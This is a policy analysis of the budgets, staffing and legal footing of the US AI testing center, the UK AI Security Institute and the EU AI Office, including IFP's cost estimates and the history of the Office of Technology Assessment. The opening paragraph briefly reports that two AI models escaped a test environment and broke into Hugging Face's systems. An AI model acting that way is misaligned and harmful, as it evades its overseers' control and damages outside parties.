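Some weaknesses in enforcement come from the Act itself rather than from staffing. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to a New York Times article that Uuk summarized, the case fell into a legal gray area because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The article also cited staffing and budget constraints as reasons for weak enforcement. More investigators could have studied the incident sooner, but hiring them would not have changed what the Act covers.

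### The next seven-year budget

The current MFF ends in December 2027, which is awkward timing for the new recruits. In the omnibus statement, the Commission estimated that the contract staff and related costs would need €7.3 million after 2027, but it couldn't commit money from a budget that didn't yet exist. Someone who joins the office in autumn 2027 will have only a few months of funding under the current MFF.

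The contract staff's jobs are probably safe, because the EU has rules for late budgets. If it fails to adopt a new long-term budget (MFF) in time, the 2027 spending ceilings continue to apply. If it also fails to agree an annual budget, the Commission can generally spend up to a twelfth of the previous year's budget each month. But Digital Europe, the program that pays these staff, is authorized only through 2027, so the EU would still have to extend or replace it.

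In July 2025, the Commission proposed the EU's next long-term budget, for 2028 to 2034. It would total almost €2 trillion and merge Digital Europe into a new European Competitiveness Fund, which would have more than €50 billion for digital technology. The AI Office's contract staff would be paid from this much larger fund, and the Commission could shift money between programs more easily. That could help the office, but it would also make it easier to move the office's money to AI factories or chip plants.

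Permanent posts depend on the ceiling for administrative spending. Press reports put the Commission's request at roughly 2,500 extra staff over the period. National governments often try to cut this spending first, because few voters will defend it. Even if they accept the whole increase, the AI Office would have to compete for the posts each year with border management, defense and trade.

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires the Commission to evaluate by 2 August 2028 whether the office needs more resources. By then, the new MFF should have been in force for seven months.

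## The three budgets compared

Only the British institute has its own published yearly budget, so comparing the three bodies requires some estimates and two exchange rates.

### One currency

DSIT planned £60 million for the institute in 2026/27. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted the extra £120 million of October 2026 to $161 million, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, the institute's plan in millions of dollars is:

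$$60 \times \frac{161}{120} = 80.5$$

This leaves out the £120 million, because the Treasury hasn't said which years it covers. Officials did give a period for a smaller item in the same package, the AI Economics Institute's £23 million over three years (Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*). The calculation also leaves out HM Treasury's £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will look for AI systems operating outside their controls. That work sounds like the institute's, but it is funded separately.

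For the US center, the best annual figure is NIST's base of $11 million, which the stopgap continues.

The AI Office needs an estimate. It has more than 140 staff, and the Commission budgets about €101,000 a year for a contract agent and €188,000 for an official. If four in five are contract agents, as the Commission's 2024 plan implied, they cost about €16.6 million a year:

$$112 \times 0.101 + 28 \times 0.188 \approx 16.6$$

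Transformer converted euros at about $1.18 each in autumn 2025, which makes this roughly $20 million. The mix of staff affects the estimate more than the year-old exchange rate does. It would be $17 million if everyone were a contract agent and $31 million if everyone were an official. None of these figures includes computing or outside contracts.

### Staff and tasks

The British institute employed around 250 people in August 2025, including about 90 technical staff, according to Transformer. The minister's more recent figure of over 100 covers only technical specialists.

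The US center's headcount is harder to establish. In 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published a cost estimate for the center that works out to about $454,000 per employee, including contracts and computing. At that rate, $11 million would support about 24 people. NIST's plans imply a similar rate, since it wants $16.053 million for 34 new positions, or about $472,000 each. The center may have more than 24 people if other agencies lend it staff.

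The table uses 5 December 2026 as its date.

| | US center | UK institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual sum | $11 million | $80.5 million | About $20 million (estimate, staff only) |
| Staff | About 24 (estimate) | About 250 | More than 140, with 71 in the compliance and safety units |
| What the money must cover | Tests of American and foreign models, voluntary standards, advice to agencies, representing US interests abroad | Tests of models, research on risks and safeguards, grants, advice to ministers | Enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, plus research funding and industrial policy |
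| End of current funding or plan | 11 December 2026 | 31 March 2030 | 31 December 2027 |
| Days left | 6 | 1,212 | 391 |
| Who could reduce it without new legislation | NIST's leaders, the commerce secretary, the White House budget office | The Treasury and the parent department | The Commission |

The people named in the last row can all act without closing the body or amending its legal basis. NIST's leaders have particularly wide discretion. IFP estimates that roughly 70% of the STRS account is flexible and suggests that NIST move some of it to the center, but a later director could use the same flexibility to move it away.

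### Six days, thirteen months and three years

The US figure of six days depends heavily on the date. When President Trump signed the full-year spending act on 23 January 2026, the center had 250 days of funding ahead of it, the most it had all year. When he signed the stopgap on 2 September, it had 100 days.

Another stopgap was the most likely next step. According to Trapnell, Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Appropriations Committee, said in November that he heard nobody talking about finishing the spending bills, only about a continuing resolution until February or March. An extension to 31 March would keep the center funded for 116 days from 5 December.

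The British institute's 1,212 days are what is left of a plan agreed among ministers, but Parliament's approval for the current year also runs out in the same 116 days, on 31 March 2027. Most of the institute's advantage over the US center therefore comes from ministers' plans. A research director can still reasonably hire on the strength of those plans. At £60 million a year, the institute could expect about £199 million more by March 2030, even without the October increase. By comparison, six days of the US center's funding come to about $180,000.

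The British government can plan further ahead than this. DSIT's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*, the October 2025 press release that confirmed the institute's £240 million, also mentions a ten-year funding commitment to the National Quantum Computing Centre.

The AI Office's 391 days are the least secure of the three. The MFF guarantees the office nothing, so the Commission could move half the office's staff to other work next month without breaching any ceiling. In the meantime, the office is protected by the Commission's legal duties, because the Commission would have to find someone else to carry them out.

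### Why simple ratios mislead

ABC News reported that the US center gets about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget. That is correct for $10 million, the center's congressional ceiling, against $80.5 million. Other figures give quite different ratios:

- Adding half of a $10 million federal loan, as IFP does, raises the center's money to $15 million, a little under a fifth of the institute's.
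- If the institute spends the whole £120 million by March 2030, its budget will average about $121 million a year, and the center's $10 million will be only a twelfth of that.
- Using the British taskforce's first £100 million, worth $134 million at the October 2026 rate, would make the gap more than 13 to 1. Spreading the money over the two years it probably covered gives less than 7 to 1.

The $15 million figure is also out of date, because IFP spread the loan over fiscal 2025 and 2026, and fiscal 2026 ended in September. Unless the center still has some of the loan left, it entered December with funding at a rate of only $11 million a year.

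The AI Office also does other work, so a fair comparison counts only the 71 staff in its compliance and safety units. On the same assumptions, they cost about $10 million a year. The EU therefore seems to spend about as much on the people who enforce its rules for AI models as the US spends on its whole testing center. The EU gets roughly three times as many people because a contract agent costs the Commission about $119,000 a year, while IFP budgets $350,000 for a technical employee in Washington.

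Some resources don't appear in the budget of the body that uses them. The British institute has priority access to national computers that other budgets pay for. It also releases its testing software, Inspect, as open source. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the US. British taxpayers therefore cover part of the cost of testing elsewhere, and the US center could need less money than a body that had to write such software itself.

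Borrowed staff distort the American figures in the same way. When another agency lends the center an employee without charging for it, the salary stays in the lender's budget. The center can lose people this way too. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported in October that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. If NIST keeps paying them, the center's budget will look the same, but an eighth of its staff of about 24 may be doing different work.

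A larger budget also doesn't guarantee access to the models. The British institute had about seven times the US center's budget, but in September 2026, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from it until US agencies had reviewed them. The institute got its access back after 17 days.

### What the US center's tasks would cost

Comparing budgets doesn't establish how much money is enough. IFP tried to work that out for the US center by listing its tasks and estimating the staff needed for each. Most of the tasks come from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, and the rest from Lutnick's announcement the month before. IFP acknowledges that the plan's recommendations don't bind agencies. IFP is also an advocate and wants Congress to raise the center's funding and the administration to request about $84 million for fiscal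 2028.

IFP costed two versions of the center. The "limited" version would need $26 million a year. It could write baseline standards and run basic tests on new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It would have to drop many secondary tasks and would have little capacity to work with industry or foreign partners.

An "equipped" center, able to do everything on the list, would need $84 million. It would test models more often and more broadly, work with the intelligence agencies on foreign AI projects, and help set up a center where banks, utilities and other companies could share reports of AI-enabled attacks. IFP divides the main work into four parts.

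| Work | Annual cost, equipped center |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI progress and running tests | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million |
| Total | $52.0 million |

The other $32 million pays for support staff, overheads, contracts and computing. IFP starts with a salary of $195,200, near the top of the normal federal scale, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs. That gives about $350,000 per employee. It then adds 10% for other overheads. On top of that larger sum it adds 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. If $P$ is the cost of all staff at $350,000 each, the total is:

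$$P \times 1.10 \times (1 + 0.10 + 0.08) = 1.298P$$

A budget of $84 million would pay for about 185 people, and $26 million for about 57. Roughly 149 of the 185 would do the work in the table.

IFP's published components don't quite add up to $84 million. IFP assumes one support employee for every six to ten technical staff, which would bring the total to between $74 million and $79 million. It describes its total as "up to" $84 million, and the difference may come from leadership posts outside the four parts. IFP may also have counted some overheads twice. The multiplier of 1.8 comes from NIST's ratio of internal operating costs to salaries, so it should already cover much of what the extra 10% is for. Removing the 10% would reduce the total to about $76 million.

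### Salaries and computing

Every item in IFP's formula is a percentage of staff costs, so a 10% change in average pay changes the total by 10%. The two main salary levels in NIST's request for 2027, $143,913 and $169,279, are well below IFP's figure. The table below shows the cost of an equipped center, in millions of dollars, at both of those salaries, at IFP's own, and at $250,000, which might attract more senior people. It also varies the share for computing.

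| Average salary | Computing at 8% | Computing at 25% | Computing at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $143,913 | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| $169,279 | 73 | 83 | 99 |
| $195,200 (IFP) | 84 | 96 | 114 |
| $250,000 | 108 | 123 | 146 |

Doubling the computing share from 8% to 16% would add only $5.7 million, or 7%, so moderate errors in that share matter less than errors in pay. But 8% could be wrong by much more than a factor of two. It gives an equipped center $5.7 million a year for computing and a limited one about $1.8 million. IFP points out that evaluators have to try many setups around a model to find its full abilities, and every attempt uses computing time. Testing agents that work for hours on a single task uses even more. AI companies or other agencies might provide some of the computing free, though. Tying the computing budget to payroll is convenient but arbitrary, because computing needs depend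 on how many models the center tests and how thoroughly.

The number of staff matters as much as their pay. With 120 people instead of 185, the center would cost about $55 million on IFP's other assumptions. IFP based its staffing figure on conversations with people at AI evaluation organizations and on the example of bodies such as the British institute. It describes the resulting $84 million as "on par with peer organizations", but that is to be expected because the staffing figure was partly based on those organizations.

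IFP may underestimate how long the center will have to pay for developing tests. It expects the center to build most of its tests early, use them for many years, and then move the engineers to other work. But tests of advanced AI tend to become obsolete sooner, because a test that every new model passes no longer distinguishes safe models from dangerous ones. If the center has to keep replacing its tests, much of the $24.6 million for developing tests and standards, the largest of the four parts, will be a permanent cost.

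IFP also calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI testing as Britain does. That looks too high. British public spending is roughly £1.3 trillion a year and US federal spending roughly $7 trillion, so the US equivalent of a £60 million institute would be about $320 million. IFP may have counted only part of British spending. The comparison is weak in any case, because testing a model costs about the same whatever the size of the country's budget.

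Despite these problems, the costing is good evidence that the center has far too little money for its full list of tasks. Even the cheapest combination in the salary table costs more than five times the center's $11 million. The costing is less useful for choosing an exact budget. The administration's request of $27 million would cover the $26 million IFP estimates for a limited center. The $20 million a year in the House Science Committee's bill would not, but it might be enough at NIST's planned salaries, which would lower the cost to between $19 million and $23 million.

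Members of that committee faced the same uncertainty when they considered the bill. Representative Jay Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million, FedScoop reported, but withdrew it because he thought it was not yet possible to know exactly what the center would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

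## What a statute protects and what it does not

The bill that Obernolte and Lofgren discussed would give the US center a founding statute, which it has never had. Supporters hope this would make the center harder to close or neglect. In a similar case, Congress's own Office of Technology Assessment had a founding statute, but Congress ended its funding in 1995 and the office closed.

### A founding act without an office

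Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise it on the likely effects of new technology. The office produced about 750 reports and papers, and its budget peaked at $21.3 million in fiscal 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. By then a new Republican majority had decided to eliminate it. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, an article from the time, quotes a Senate Republican committee's view that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of the office's duties. Closing the office saved about one seventy-thousandth of federal spending. The Harvard Ash Center's *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024) calls the closure part of a "largely symbolic cost-savings effort".

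Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment without repealing the 1972 act that created it. The 1996 spending act for the legislative branch provided $3.6 million for an "orderly closure" and nothing for further work. President Clinton vetoed the first version, but only because he thought Congress shouldn't fund itself before finishing the other spending bills. The same text soon became law, and the office's funding ended in February 1996.

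The Office of Technology Assessment's founding act is still in the US Code. It provides for a director with a term of up to six years and a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. These rules kept either party from controlling the office, and members of both defended it. The office's closing report credits Amo Houghton, the board's Republican chairman, with leading the defense until House and Senate negotiators made the final decision. But the act couldn't make Congress appropriate money, and the majority had decided not to.

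Members of Congress have tried to bring the office back ever since. The table lists the main attempts to fund it, most of them taken from a history by the Congressional Research Service.

| Year | Proposal | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Authorization bill | $20 million a year | No action after referral to committee |
| 2003 | Authorization bill | $20 million a year | No action after referral to committee |
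| 2007 | Part of an energy bill | $25 million a year | No action after referral to committee |
| 2011, 2014 | Amendments to spending bills | $2.5 million each | House rejected both |
| 2016 | Amendment to a spending bill | $2.5 million | House rejected it, 179 to 223 |
| 2017 | Amendment to a spending bill | $2.5 million | House rejected it |
| 2019 | House spending bill | $6 million | House passed it, but the final act left the money out |
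| 2026 | Bill to rename and update the office | None specified | Introduced in late October |

The $2.5 million amendments could have reopened the office with about an eighth of its last full budget, but the authorization bills alone would not have. Because the 1972 act is still in force, Congress could restart the office by funding it and appointing a new board and advisory council. That is easier than passing a new founding law, but Congress hasn't done it in three decades.

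Sponsors announced the latest bill in U.S. Representative Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). Will (2026) reported in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* that it also specifies no funding, although supporters had most recently asked for $6 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) argues that a new office would last if members of Congress made a habit of bringing it their questions early.

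OTA's closure clearly shows that a legislature can end a statutory body by withholding money. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the office had an unusually narrow set of users. It worked for Congress, so the people who lost its services were the people who voted to close it. No company, state or citizen had a right to its reports. Congress could also send the work elsewhere. From 2002 it asked GAO to do technology assessments, and GAO had produced 16 by 2019.

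### A program with centers in every state

NIST's Manufacturing Extension Partnership also has a statute, the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988, but several presidents have tried to end its funding. NIST helps pay for centers in all fifty states and Puerto Rico that advise small and medium-sized manufacturers. State governments, clients and other outside sources match the federal money.

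The administration's 2027 request would give the program nothing. According to the House Science Committee's July briefing, it would use money left over from 2026 for an "orderly shutdown", cut 89 NIST positions and require the centers to support themselves. The administration sought the same result in 2026, but Congress provided $175 million. The House bill for 2027 again includes $175 million, according to Gates and Szakal.

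The executive branch also tried to shrink the program without waiting for Congress. In April 2025 NIST told centers in ten states that it would not renew their agreements, although Congress had funded the program for the year. Members of both parties objected, and within weeks NIST restored the centers' funding through the end of the fiscal year without a court order. The statute gave the objectors something to cite, but their complaints seem to have caused the reversal.

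In 2004, the Bush administration wanted to phase out most of the program's funding, and Congress cut it from about $106 million to about $39 million. A year later Congress restored it to about $107 million. The program had a statute throughout, so the statute can't explain either change. The centers' supporters didn't prevent the cut, but they probably helped reverse it once manufacturers and state governments could see what they were losing.

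Supporters in every state are therefore the better explanation for the program's survival, though they don't guarantee it. The US center has no comparable network. It has perhaps two dozen staff, and a senator from Iowa or Maine would hear few complaints if it lost half its money. Its natural defenders are AI companies that want a single federal tester, national security officials, and advocacy groups like the 26 that wrote to House appropriators in April 2026. Those groups can be influential, but only if they notice the cut.

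### Authorized sums and real ones

Congress can also keep a program's statute in force and authorize more money for it, then provide much less. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized funding for NIST for each year from 2023 to 2027. The table compares the amounts authorized for 2023 with the regular funding Congress provided, in millions of dollars.

| | Authorized for 2023 | Provided for 2023 | Provided for 2026 |
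|---|---|---|---|
| NIST laboratories | About 979 | 890 | 843.9 |
| Manufacturing Extension Partnership | About 275 | 175 | 175 |

In the first year the laboratories got about $89 million less than the act authorized, and the manufacturing program got about $100 million less. The act authorized more for NIST in total in later years, but laboratory funding fell. By 2026 the laboratories had $135 million less than Congress had authorized for them three years earlier, before adjusting for inflation.

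Different committees write authorizations and appropriations. The science committees don't have to find the money, so they can easily authorize generous amounts. Appropriators have to fit NIST into the same bill as the Justice Department and NASA. In 2023 Congress also agreed to limit total discretionary spending for the next two years, which left less room for the increases it had authorized in the summer of 2022.

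The same act appropriated $50 billion over several years for the Commerce Department's semiconductor programs, and the department could spend that money without waiting for annual appropriations bills. Congress could fund a program in its founding statute, and it chose to do so for chip factories but not for NIST's laboratories.

A program can also be funded without an authorization. House rules allow members to object to spending that no law has authorized, but the House often waives those rules. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that Congress provided about $516 billion for fiscal 2024 to activities whose authorizations had expired. The US center has spent public money since 2024 without an authorization of its own. A figure in an authorization act can still help a program's supporters, who can cite it when they ask for more money, but a low figure can hurt them because appropriators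 may treat it as a ceiling.

### The bills to write the US center into law

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9363, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), on 18 June 2026, and the original sponsors included a Democrat, Valerie Foushee. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), prepared for the committee's vote a week later, directs the commerce secretary to establish the center within 60 days of enactment and to appoint a director within three months. The center would test American and foreign AI systems, through voluntary agreements where companies are willing, and support NIST's work on standards, but it would have no power to regulate.

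H.R. 9363 would limit NIST's freedom to drop the center, even though it guarantees no money. Under *Lincoln v. Vigil*, an agency with a lump-sum appropriation can drop a program only if no statute requires it. NIST can currently treat the center as one of many permitted uses of its laboratory money. If the bill became law, NIST would have to pay for some kind of center from that account even in a year when Congress named no sum for it.

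The bill doesn't specify how large that center would have to be. It authorizes $20 million a year, or $120 million by the end of fiscal 2032, but sets no minimum. It lets the secretary appoint as many staff as the secretary considers necessary, which could be 200 or 10. A director and a handful of analysts could carry out most of the duties in the bill, though not very well.

The bill also says the center's director "may" release the results of evaluations, which leaves the decision to the director. This wording would not have prevented the halt in publication that ABC News reported. The deadline for appointing a director is more useful to a center without a permanent leader, but the bill doesn't give the director a fixed term.

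Another provision would help the center compete with AI companies for staff. The secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal federal pay rules, at salaries up to the vice president's. Fifteen experts would be a majority of a 24-person center, but about 8% of the 185-person center that IFP costed. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the 15-person cap and then withdrew it, as he did with his amendment to authorize $100 million a year. Roll Call reported that he acknowledged the right number of experts wasn't yet clear.

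Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, also favored a higher sum but wanted to avoid anything that might "undermine future progress on the bill". That was reasonable if a small authorization had a better chance of passing. But the bill would authorize less than the $27 million the administration had already requested for 2027.

The statute would also be temporary, because its provisions on the center would expire five years after enactment. Even if President Trump signed the bill in December 2026, they would end in December 2031. The bill authorizes money through fiscal 2032, which ends in September 2032, so the center would have no statutory basis for more than nine months of that fiscal year unless Congress renewed the law. Without renewal, the center would again depend on the secretary's decision. An expiry date forces lawmakers to review a program, but this one would remove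 much of the permanence that is the usual reason for wanting a statute.

The committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, the last action listed in AIP's legislative tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Like the House spending bill, it will lapse if it hasn't become law by 3 January, but the subject will probably come up again. Dille (2026) reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that the industry group Chamber of Progress was already lobbying the incoming Democratic majority.

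Obernolte has also worked with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a much larger proposal. Their discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would put the center into law and authorize $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2029, according to FedScoop. That is five times the annual sum in H.R. 9363, for half as many years, and Obernolte's withdrawn amendment would have raised the smaller bill's annual sum to match. Like H.R. 9363, the draft would let the center pay technical experts more than the usual federal limits, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

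The draft with the larger funding figure would also block many state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Safety advocates, labor groups and Democrats objected to blocking state laws, while some Republicans objected to new regulation. The narrower bill avoided both disputes and passed its committee without opposition. The draft offers more money but is therefore less likely to pass.

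A third House bill, H.R. 8516, would have NIST's director establish the center "subject to the availability of appropriations", according to the text reproduced by Bill Sponsor. NIST could use this wording to justify doing little when its budget is tight. H.R. 9363 lacks the phrase and so imposes a stronger duty, because NIST could not so easily cite a lack of funds while it still had a laboratory account of more than $800 million.

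### How long agencies last

Political scientists have tried to measure whether the way a government creates an agency affects the agency's survival. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman compared lists of federal organizations from 1923 and 1973 and found that 148 of the 175 on the first list, about 85%, had survived. His finding helped spread the idea that government agencies almost never disappear.

David Lewis challenged Kaufman's conclusion in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002). Kaufman sampled only organizations that existed in 1923, so he missed those that had closed before then, soon after they were created, and those that the government both created and closed between his two dates. Lewis used the *United States Government Manual* to follow more than 400 administrative agencies created between 1946 and 1997. The government had terminated 62% of them by the end of that period.

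Lewis used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. It estimates a hazard, which is the chance that an agency ends in a given year if it has lasted until then:

$$h(t) = P(\text{ends in year } t \mid \text{still exists at the start of year } t)$$

Small differences in the annual hazard add up over time. An agency with a constant 3% hazard has about a 54% chance of lasting twenty years, since $0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$, compared with about 74% at a 1.5% hazard. The method can also include agencies that still exist when the data end, whose full lifespans nobody knows yet.

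Lewis found that political turnover was one of the main causes of termination, and that agencies were more at risk when politicians opposed to them came to power. The US center has already been through one such change. It kept its staff and parent organization but lost its name and some of its tasks. Anyone adding it to a dataset like Lewis's would have to decide whether the AI Safety Institute survived in 2025 or ended.

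In a 2004 article, Lewis found that agencies with more insulation from the president tended to last longer. The insulating features he considered included a location outside the cabinet departments, a board instead of a single head, and fixed terms for leaders. An agency usually needs a statute to have such features, so his finding is evidence that statutes help agencies last. But that evidence concerns statutes that create independence, and H.R. 9363 would create little. It would leave the center inside the Commerce Department, under a single director whom the secretary appoints. Lewis's results therefore don't show how many years such a statute would add to the center's life.

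Statutory agencies may also last longer for reasons that have little to do with their statutes. An agency usually needs many supporters to get a founding act through Congress, and the same supporters can defend its budget later. Lewis could control statistically for some differences between agencies, but support in Congress is difficult to measure. In such data, the manufacturing program would appear to show that statutes protect agencies, although it seems to have survived mainly because of its supporters.

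The data also record only whether an agency exists, not how much it can do. The manufacturing program's 63% cut in 2004 would not count as a termination, so survival figures probably make statutory agencies look safer from budget cuts than they are.

### What a statutory duty can force

A statute makes a body harder to abolish. A commerce secretary could close the US center with a memo, while repealing a founding act would take a vote of both chambers and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. Ending debate in the Senate would usually also take 60 votes. But a statute does not necessarily prevent deep staff cuts. President Trump wanted to close the Education Department in 2025, and his officials accepted that only Congress could abolish it. The department still announced in March that it would cut its staff from about 4,100 to about 2,200, and in July the Supreme Court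 let the cuts go ahead while lawsuits continued.

A statute can also give a body its own income, such as fees from companies. It can create duties that others can enforce in court, which is the strongest argument against the claim that a body's budget always matters more than its legal basis.

The best example is a dispute over nuclear waste. A 1982 act required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide whether the government could store waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Obama administration opposed the project, Congress stopped providing new money for the review, and the commission shut it down with about $11 million from earlier years still unspent. South Carolina, Washington state and others sued. In August 2013 a federal appeals court voted two to one to order the commission to resume work. The majority held that an agency with some money for a statutory task can't refuse to start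 because it lacks the money to finish.

The commission resumed work and completed its safety evaluation in January 2015. The statute required it to spend the money it had on carrying out its duty, but did not require anyone to provide the rest, and the court could not order Congress to appropriate more. A decade after the ruling, the commission had still not made a final decision.

A similar lawsuit over the US center would be harder to win, even with H.R. 9363 in force. The states that sued over Yucca Mountain had nuclear waste within their borders and could show that delay harmed them. Few people could show such a direct injury from an AI test that was never run. Courts also order agencies to take specific actions that a law requires, but are reluctant to supervise general programs. A judge might enforce the deadline for establishing the center, but would be unlikely to decide how many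 models it should test.

### Does the AI Act oblige anyone to fund the AI Office?

The AI Act goes further than the American bills because it gives the European Commission a legal duty to enforce it, which others can cite if the Commission neglects enforcement. But that duty is no more specific about staff or money than the Commission's duty to develop expertise in AI.

Article 88 gives the Commission sole power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. This requirement does not affect the Commission's power to organize itself, so the Commission can move the office's staff as long as it still enforces the rules.

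Article 70 of the EU AI Act requires each national government to give its own AI authorities adequate money, staff and equipment, but the Act has no equivalent for the AI Office. The word "adequate" leaves governments wide discretion over how much to provide, and many of them missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their national authorities.

EU budget law also separates legal duties from funding. Under Article 310 of the EU's governing treaty, the Commission generally needs both a legal act and a budget entry before it can spend. The AI Act is the legal act, but the national governments and the European Parliament decide on the budget entry each year, and the Act does not specify what they must approve.

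The Act does give some outsiders ways to press the Commission. Companies that build products on someone else's general-purpose model can complain that its provider has broken the rules, and the scientific panel can send the AI Office formal warnings about dangerous models. Governments and the Parliament can sue the Commission for failing to act, after asking it to act and waiting two months. The EU's courts could then declare the failure unlawful, but they generally leave the Commission free to set its own priorities. If the Commission lost a case over one neglected model, it could comply by reassigning investigators from another.

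## Money from outside the annual vote

Some government bodies get money that no legislature votes on each year, such as loans, gifts and fees. US agencies must normally hand outside income to the Treasury, and GAO regards unauthorized income as an improper addition to the budget Congress chose. Each alternative source therefore needs a law authorizing it. Each also gives someone new a say over the agency.

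### Extra money for the US center

IFP identifies five sources that could supplement the center's appropriation.

| Source | Who decides | How much | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology Modernization Fund | A board of government IT officials | $10 million | Fiscal 2025 and 2026 |
| Non-Recurring Expenses Fund | The Commerce Department's leaders | Typically tens of millions a year for the whole department | One-time projects |
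| Paid work for other agencies | The agencies that order it | The cost of the work | The length of each order |
| Borrowed staff | The lender | The salaries of the people lent | Usually up to two years for staff from outside government |
| A NIST foundation | Congress, then donors | Unknown | As long as donors give |

Congress created the Technology Modernization Fund in 2017, mainly to help agencies replace outdated computer systems. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the fund, announced the award to the AI Safety Institute in July 2024 in *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). The institute was to build evaluation tools, test models and safeguards, issue guidance and do research, so that federal agencies could check AI systems before using them. The center's current task list is broader and includes assessing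 foreign models.

IFP calls the award a loan, but Representative Haley Stevens called it a "one-time grant" in FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*. The right description depends on the repayment terms, which GSA left out of its announcement. The fund's governing law requires a written repayment agreement. Agencies originally had to repay everything, normally within five years, but since 2021 the board has let some projects repay only part. If NIST had to repay the full $10 million over five years, it would owe $2 million a year, about 18% of the center's $11 million base.

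The fund also pays in installments, so an agency may not yet have all the money it was awarded. OpenOMB's *Technology Modernization Fund*, a record of White House budget office decisions, lists a planned transfer of $4.3 million to Commerce for the AI project, later revised to zero. That could mean the budget office canceled the transfer, or only that the transfer had gone through and moved to another line. An estimated opening balance of $308 million in the same record was also revised to zero, which suggests that officials were updating estimates rather than canceling projects.

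A second award would be hard to count on. The fund invested about $1.03 billion in 68 unclassified projects between fiscal 2018 and 2025, according to GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026), so the center's share was about 1%. Although the fund was outside the annual vote, it still needed Congress to keep it open, and its authority expired in December 2025, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Awarded $28 million To Modernize Technology Infrastructure*. Stevens made a similar point in 2024, when she said that AI safety required "consistent and sufficient appropriations". She and Obernolte had asked for another $10 million for the institute, but Congress did not provide it.

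The Commerce Department's Non-Recurring Expenses Fund collects expired money that the department's programs didn't spend. Congress intended the fund for technology systems and buildings, so it could pay for secure computers more easily than for salaries. NIST's laboratory money doesn't expire, so the center would compete for money that other programs left unspent. The fund would make the center less dependent on Congress but more dependent on the commerce secretary, who already controls its leadership and tasks.

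Under the Economy Act of 1932, one agency can pay another to do work at cost. The Department of Homeland Security could pay the center to test a model the department wanted to use. But the paying agency would choose the test, and few agencies are likely to pay for research on dangers that don't yet affect them. The money also keeps its original deadline, so money from a one-year appropriation can't give the center a reserve for later years.

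Borrowed staff can start sooner than new recruits. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities, state governments and some nonprofits lend employees, and federal agencies can lend staff too. GAO generally allows an agency to lend staff for free only if their work relates to the agency's own mission or the loan costs it very little. The lender can recall them. IFP considers borrowed staff and paid work useful stopgaps, but not enough even for its limited, $26 million version of the center.

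### The proposed NIST foundation

A bipartisan bill, the Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act, would create a nonprofit foundation to raise money for NIST's work. The House Science Committee approved an earlier version in June 2024, but it didn't become law. Stevens and Obernolte reintroduced the bill in the House in April 2025, and four senators reintroduced it in the Senate, as reported in FedScoop's *Bipartisan bill to foster public-private partnerships for NIST reintroduced in House, Senate*. In 2026 IFP still described its passage as uncertain. Like the bills to write the center into law, it will lapse on 3 January unless enacted by then.

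The foundation would resemble those that support the National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It could pay for fellowships, awards and training, according to The Quantum Insider's *EPIC Act Reintroduced to Establish NIST Foundation for Standards and Metrology*. This could let the center bring in researchers who would not take a permanent federal job. IFP expects the center would still need appropriations for its core work.

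Donors would decide how much to give and could specify what the money was for. The most likely large donors for AI research include the companies whose models the center tests. A fellowship funded by one of these companies might be harmless if NIST chose the fellow and the work, but the company could end it at any time.

### The EU's fee on large platforms

The EU charges companies for supervision under the Digital Services Act. Each year the European Commission estimates what it will cost to supervise the largest online platforms and search engines in the following year, and divides the cost among their providers. In simplified form, before the cap, the fee for service $i$ is:

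$$F_i = C \times \frac{U_i T_i}{\sum_j U_j T_j}$$

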